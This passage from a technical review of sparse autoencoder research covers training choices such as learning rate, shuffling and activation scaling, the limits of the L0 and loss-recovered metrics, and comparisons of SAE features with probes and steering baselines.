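| Anthropic, April 2024 | 0.00005 | 2,048 or 4,096 | about 410 or 819 million |
| Lieberum and colleagues | 0.00007 | 4,096 | 4 to 16 billion |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | 0.0002 | 32,768 | varies |
| chanind-goodfire | 0.0003 | 4,096 | about 500 million |

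The best learning rate depends on the run. Templeton and colleagues found that it fell roughly as a power law as they used more compute, and they extrapolated that trend to choose rates for their largest runs. A small, short run can therefore use a higher rate than a large, long one. Batch size also matters. Anthropic's 2025 default learning rate is four times its 2024 default, but the batches are at least eight times as large, which makes the gradients less noisy.

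Bricken and colleagues tried lowering the learning rate during training and saw no improvement, but Anthropic's 2024 recipe decays it to zero over the last 20% of steps. chanind-goodfire and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* also start the decay at that point. There is still no standard schedule. Stevens notes that OpenAI used no decay, and he prefers a linear warm-up followed by a cosine decay over the rest of training.

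### Shuffling

Language models produce activations one passage at a time, and neighbouring tokens tend to have similar ones. Most people who train SAEs therefore collect activations from many passages in a buffer and mix them before drawing a batch. Bricken and colleagues ran their model on 40 million passages, took the activations for 250 tokens from each and shuffled them together.

Conmy usually shuffled a buffer of 2¹⁹ (524,288) tokens. All three SAEs he trained without shuffling landed on the Pareto frontier, though he had expected them to do much worse. They seemed better than the runs that combined his best settings for everything else, and had trained for fewer steps. He checked that his training and test data were different. An early result on another model was ambiguous, and any effect in either direction was small.

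Rajamanoharan and colleagues contradicted this in a footnote that cites Conmy's post. When they trained on Pythia-2.8B with sequences of 2,048 tokens, they found it important to shuffle their buffer of a million activations. They gave no figures and changed both the model and the sequence length, so it's unclear from the footnote which change made the difference.

Simple arithmetic supports the sequence-length explanation. Both teams used batches of 4,096 tokens, so an unshuffled batch would contain 32 of Conmy's 128-token passages but only two 2,048-token sequences. With two sequences, each update would fit the SAE to just two stretches of text, and features for any other subject would get almost no useful gradient. Conmy's data were much better mixed than Pythia's would have been, although several passages could come from one long document and he thought the correlations remained high.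 Bricken and colleagues also listed too many tokens per passage among the causes of dead features.

The model could also matter. GELU-1L has only one layer to combine information from earlier tokens, whereas a deep model can build a representation of the document's topic or style that nearly every token shares. That would make activations from one sequence more alike, whatever its length. Training on Pythia with unshuffled 128-token passages would help separate the two explanations. If sequence length is the cause, the lack of shuffling should do little harm there.

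Shuffling has remained standard. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations in groups of about a million. They guessed that a perfect shuffle of the whole dataset would not help much, but did not test this and invited others to do so. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), which compares SAEs on normally and adversarially trained models, used a buffer of roughly 500,000 tokens, almost exactly the size of Conmy's. Shuffling this much adds little overhead, so Conmy's three runs are a weak reason to stop doing it.

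### Scaling the activations

The only normalization Conmy mentions in the post is averaging the squared error over the input dimensions. This makes λ less dependent on the number of neurons, but it doesn't help when activations have larger values in one layer than in another.

To see why that matters, take an SAE and multiply all its inputs by a positive number s. Keep the encoder and decoder matrices, and multiply both biases by s. The feature activations and the reconstruction then also become s times as large, and the loss becomes

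(1/n) ‖sx − sx̂‖² + λ ‖sf‖₁ = s² × [(1/n) ‖x − x̂‖² + (λ/s) ‖f‖₁]

Multiplying the inputs by s multiplies the squared error by s² but the L1 penalty only by s. Factoring s² out of the loss does not change which SAE has the lowest loss, so the effect on the best solution is the same as dividing λ by s. If a second layer has activations ten times as large as those in the first, it needs λ = 0.08 to get the sparsity that 0.008 gives there.

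The problem is worse for SAEs that penalise L0 directly, as those in Gemma Scope do. The number of active features doesn't change when the inputs grow, so multiplying the inputs by s is like dividing λ by s². If activations are ten times larger in one layer than in another, λ must be a hundred times larger there. Lieberum and colleagues found that activation sizes in Gemma 2 varied by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so without rescaling they would have had to search for a new λ for each one.

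Google's researchers divided all the activations at each site by one fixed number, chosen so that the average squared length was one. After training, they built this number into the SAE's weights so that users can feed it raw activations. McDougall and colleagues used the same method. Anthropic's 2024 recipe makes the average length √n instead, so a λ chosen under one scaling can't be reused directly under the other, even with the same loss function. On Gemma 2 2B, where √n is 48 (n = 2,304), an L1 coefficient of 5 under Anthropic's scaling would correspond to about 0.1 under Google's.

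Rajamanoharan and colleagues had earlier changed the loss instead of the data. For their standard SAEs on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, they divided the squared error by the average length of the activations. When the inputs grow by a factor of s, the error term then grows by s²/s = s, as the L1 term does, so λ needs no adjustment.

A single scale factor makes datasets comparable, but it leaves large differences between tokens within a dataset. chanind-goodfire found that activations at the first position of a sequence were about 14 times as long as ordinary ones in Gemma-2-2b and 55 times as long in Qwen2.5-3B. Because the loss squares the error, one such token in Qwen can count as much as 3,000 ordinary tokens with the same relative error. Lieberum and colleagues left out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* also excluded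 start tokens, along with any activation more than ten times a reference length. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* and *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead rescaled each token's activation to length √n. This stops large activations from dominating, but it removes each activation's original length from the SAE's input.

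Rescaling multiplies the average and the spread of the activations by the same number, so their ratio γ doesn't change. It therefore doesn't fix activations whose average is far from zero, a problem Simon and colleagues linked to features that are dead from the start.

TopK SAEs need rescaling less because they have no λ. Multiplying all the feature activations by s doesn't change which k are largest. k is a count, so it does not depend on scale, although Stevens recommends scaling the data so that k means the same thing for models of different sizes. The recipes at chanind-goodfire are consistent with the algebra, since their JumpReLU recipe, which has a sparsity coefficient, required input normalization and their BatchTopK recipes did not.

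## Do sparsity and loss recovered show that an SAE is good?

Most of the advice so far relies on two scores, L0 and loss recovered. They work reasonably well for comparing similar SAEs trained on the same activations. But researchers have since found SAEs that score better yet have less interpretable features, and others that score well even with weights held close to random values. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark paper that Conmy co-wrote, describes a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient.

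### The zero-ablation baseline

Loss recovered depends on how much damage zero ablation does, which varies enormously from one part of a model to another. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, whose paper on Gated SAEs has Conmy as joint first author, published the losses behind their scores. These are three of their standard SAEs on Gemma-7B:

| Site | L0 | Clean loss | Spliced loss | Zero-ablated loss | Loss recovered |
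|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 20 | 46.4 | 2.543 | 2.892 | 19.589 | 98% |
| MLP output, layer 13 | 22.6 | 2.543 | 2.566 | 2.588 | 47% |
| Attention output, layer 27 | 0.0 | 2.543 | 2.429 | 3.082 | 121% |

The first SAE raises the loss by 0.35 and the second by only 0.024, yet the first scores twice as high on loss recovered. This is because zeroing the residual stream deletes everything the earlier layers computed, while zeroing this MLP in Gemma-7B barely raises the loss. A rule that SAEs should recover 90% of the loss would allow an increase of 1.7 at the first site but only 0.005 at the second.

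The third SAE has almost no active features, so it outputs little more than the constant b. It scores above 100% because replacing this attention output with its average lowers the loss. The team attributed this to a mismatch between its dataset and Gemma's training data.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore think that mean ablation, which replaces activations with their average, is a better baseline than zeros. Another option is to report the increase in loss directly:

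increase in loss = (1 − loss recovered) × (zero-ablated loss − clean loss)

They also point out that neither change would affect their conclusions. At any one site, the second factor is the same for every SAE, so the SAE with the highest loss recovered also has the smallest increase in loss. Conmy's ranking wouldn't change either, since he compared SAEs trained on the same activations of GELU-1L. But this doesn't help anyone judge the 79% that worried him, because that figure depends on how badly Anthropic's model performs without its MLP.

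### Better scores with worse features

In February 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried to fix shrinkage, a side effect of the L1 penalty. Suppose an input is exactly c times one feature's decoder direction. With the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λf, the best activation f for that feature is c − λ/2 instead of c, so the SAE underestimates it. The researchers replaced λf with

(A/B) tanh(Bf)

where A and B are constants. Near zero, this penalty rises with slope A, much like an L1 penalty. For large activations it levels off, which removes the pressure to shrink them.

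The new SAEs had a better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but their features were much harder to interpret. Many more features fired very often, and the most frequent fired on over 10% of tokens. The team tried a wide range of values for A and B without fixing this, and set the method aside. Someone choosing between penalties by Conmy's two scores would have picked the one that produced less interpretable features.

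L0 can't detect this problem because it is just the sum of the features' firing rates. An L0 of 50 could come from 50,000 features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens, or from 500 that each fire on 10%.

Sam Marks had suspected that frequent features made his SAEs look better than they were, so he tested what those features contributed. One of his SAEs, trained on an MLP output in the six-layer model Pythia-70M, had 8,192 features, an L0 of 175 and 90% loss recovered. When he removed the 2,041 features that fired on more than 3.8% of tokens, L0 fell to just under 40 and loss recovered to 77.9%. A wider SAE he had trained with a larger penalty had about the same L0 and 76.5% loss recovered. The pruned SAE was slightly better on loss recovered but worse on squared error, so even two measures of reconstruction can rank SAEs differently.

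L0 also counts a barely active feature the same as a strongly active one. This may be why Anthropic could cut L0 by 30% in some of its April 2024 runs while the squared error hardly changed.

The scores also depend on the encoder and decoder together, though some uses need only the decoder's directions. Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind tested decoders separately by replacing a trained SAE's encoder with gradient pursuit, a search algorithm that chooses features for each input. This let him set L0 to any value without retraining. On the MLP activations of a one-layer model, the best decoder came from an SAE with an L0 of 99, even when the algorithm used far fewer features per token. An SAE that looks good at an L0 of 20 may therefore have learned worse directions than one trained with a smaller sparsity penalty. However, Smith still judged the decoders by loss recovered, and he saw no obvious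 difference in interpretability when he inspected a few features by hand.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a larger human check in the Gated SAE paper. Their Gated SAEs needed about half as many active features as standard SAEs for a similar reconstruction. Raters judged whether 342 features from the two types of SAE were interpretable, without knowing which type each feature came from. Answers were scored 0 for no, 1 for maybe and 2 for yes. Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. So a large improvement in the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction came with a small gain in interpretability, or possibly none.

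### Tests of the features themselves

Aiming for sparsity can make features worse. Suppose one feature stands for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Both should fire on "short". But if the SAE adds the "starts with S" direction to the decoder column of the "short" feature, it can reconstruct the same activation with one active feature instead of two. L0 falls and loss recovered stays the same, but the "starts with S" feature no longer fires on "short", although anyone reading its label would expect it to. Researchers call this feature absorption.

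Karvonen and colleagues measured absorption as one of eight tests on more than 200 SAEs, covering seven designs. They trained these on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Other tests measure:

- whether a language model can use a short description of a feature to predict where it fires
- how well a single feature identifies a labelled concept, such as a profession
- whether editing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as its language
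- whether suppressing features can remove the model's knowledge of a subject without harming the rest, a test that Conmy helped to implement

The two standard scores did not reliably predict the results. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested sets of features to capture general and specific concepts together, recovered less of the loss at a given L0 than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but did best on five of the eight tests, especially at L0 values between 40 and 200. ReLU SAEs, the kind Conmy trained, were worst on loss recovered but best at identifying a concept with a single feature when L0 was above 200.

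Conmy's first recommendation was to make SAEs wide, but in these tests wider SAEs were not always better. Loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved with width. However, absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Most designs also did worse on spurious correlation removal, which tests whether switching off a few features can stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant clue such as gender. SAEs of all widths were trained on the same amount of data, and the wider ones may have needed more. Karvonen and colleagues did not vary resampling, warm-up or shuffling, so we don't know how Conmy's other choices would affect these results.

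Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that two of the newer tests, spurious correlation removal and a related one, could give worse scores as an SAE trained for longer, and recommended against using them. This weakens part of the case against width, but not the absorption result, which Chanin did not audit.

Plain squared error separated SAEs more clearly than any other test did. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three random seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. This partly supports Conmy's approach, since reconstruction scores can detect small differences that other tests would miss. But Chanin warns that a precise metric can still measure the wrong thing.

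### Random seeds

If SAEs found the features that a model uses, training an SAE twice from different random starting weights should produce mostly the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of separately trained SAEs. They counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too. Two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features, despite seeing the same data in the same order. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30%. Many of the unshared features were interpretable, so a single training run misses some interpretable features.

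ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, the design Conmy used, were more consistent than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. TopK SAEs usually have a better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered, though. Conmy's choice of widths and short training runs probably made his SAEs less consistent, because Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider SAEs and more overlap after longer training.

Differences between seeds may matter less than the percentages suggest. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The others have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. But different SAEs seem to divide up the same small subspaces in different ways, so these less stable features are not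 just noise. Loss recovered can therefore stay almost the same while many of the rarer features change. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* likewise concludes that SAEs can behave similarly without reproducing the same features.

### Random baselines

In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers thought that automated interpretability scores added some information to L0 and loss recovered, but warned that the scores had systematic biases. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. The two sets of SAEs often got similar interpretability scores, although the random models had learned nothing about language. Features from the random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, a pattern that a short description can capture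 well.

This result is less of a concern for one-layer models. The gap between trained and random models was clearer at small sizes, and Bricken and colleagues had distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one using such scores. Heap and colleagues also note that loss recovered is meaningful only for trained models, because a random model predicts text badly with or without an SAE.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the language model intact and restricted what the SAE could learn. One baseline had a fixed random encoder and another a fixed random decoder. In a third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, each decoder column had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. They trained these and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens. With JumpReLU SAEs at an L0 of 160 on Gemma-2-2B, the share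 of variance explained was:

| SAE | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 |
| Random encoder | 0.60 |
| Random decoder | 0.58 |

Korznikov and colleagues also report that their baselines nearly matched fully trained SAEs on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on identifying concepts from single features (0.69 against 0.72). On the Paris editing test, the baselines scored 0.73 and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72.

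The soft-frozen SAE is a less random baseline than its name suggests, because its columns still have plenty of room to learn. A column with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction perpendicular to the starting one. Reconstruction distinguished the fully trained SAE from the two SAEs with completely fixed parts. The results cast more doubt on the concept test, where an SAE with a random decoder matched a fully trained one at an L0 of 225.

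The same paper includes a test on synthetic data, where the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues gave each of 3,200 features a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and TopK recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200.

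This shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features, but the test has unusually many active features for its size, one for every five dimensions. An SAE with an L0 of 100 on Conmy's 2,048 neurons has about one active feature for every 20 neurons. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, and explicitly say they are not judging SAEs themselves.

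### Do SAEs beat simpler methods?

Conmy may have tuned his SAEs using imperfect metrics, but this alone would not make SAEs a poor tool, since researchers could choose better ones by other tests. To judge whether SAEs are a good tool, researchers need to compare them with other methods on a practical task.

Much of this work has used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect something in a model's activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and Engels, 2025) tested probes built from SAE features in difficult conditions, including scarce data and wrong labels. These probes did not consistently beat the baselines. The accompanying post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the team found a strong enough baseline. It also warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance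 on such tasks.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published another negative result. Conmy, the third author, worked on the probing experiments and on adapting SAEs to chat data. The team trained probes on one set of prompts to detect harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They then tested the probes on different datasets and unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The test also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

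A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using one SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, it fitted the training data but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one on the original activations, so the SAE had probably discarded information about harmful intent. Loss recovered could easily be high anyway, because it is an average over ordinary text, where that information may rarely affect the next token.

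After these and other negative results, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They recommended that future work focus much less on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on understanding why SAEs fall short on practical tasks.

Smith and colleagues noted that the model might not represent harmful intent as a single basic concept, in which case the SAE could have worked as intended while the probe combined many concepts. Probes also need labelled examples of something the researcher already wants to detect. Smith and colleagues were still hopeful about SAEs, most of all for investigating unexplained behaviour, where researchers don't yet know what to look for.

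In their own project, for example, SAE features revealed that harmful and harmless prompts in the training data differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before running the comparison, which may have helped the linear probes by preventing them from learning irrelevant cues. But Kantamneni and Engels found such problems with simpler methods too, and semantic search was a good baseline for SAEs in an exercise on auditing models. Strong baselines like these count against SAEs, but they also suggest that the tasks were easier than they first seemed and that interpretability methods in general have fewer clear advantages than researchers had hoped.

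SAE features can sometimes also be used to control a model. In 2024, Conmy and Nanda found a feature for anger in an SAE trained on GPT-2 XL. At the same level of damage to the model's predictions, adding the feature's direction to the model's activations produced angry text more effectively than an existing steering method did. Conmy and Nanda did not consider the SAE particularly good, and most of its features were dead. But a similar attempt to make the model talk about weddings, using hand-picked interpretable features, worked much less well than the existing method.

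Even after the negative results of early 2025, laboratories continued to release SAEs for others to use, including Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope.
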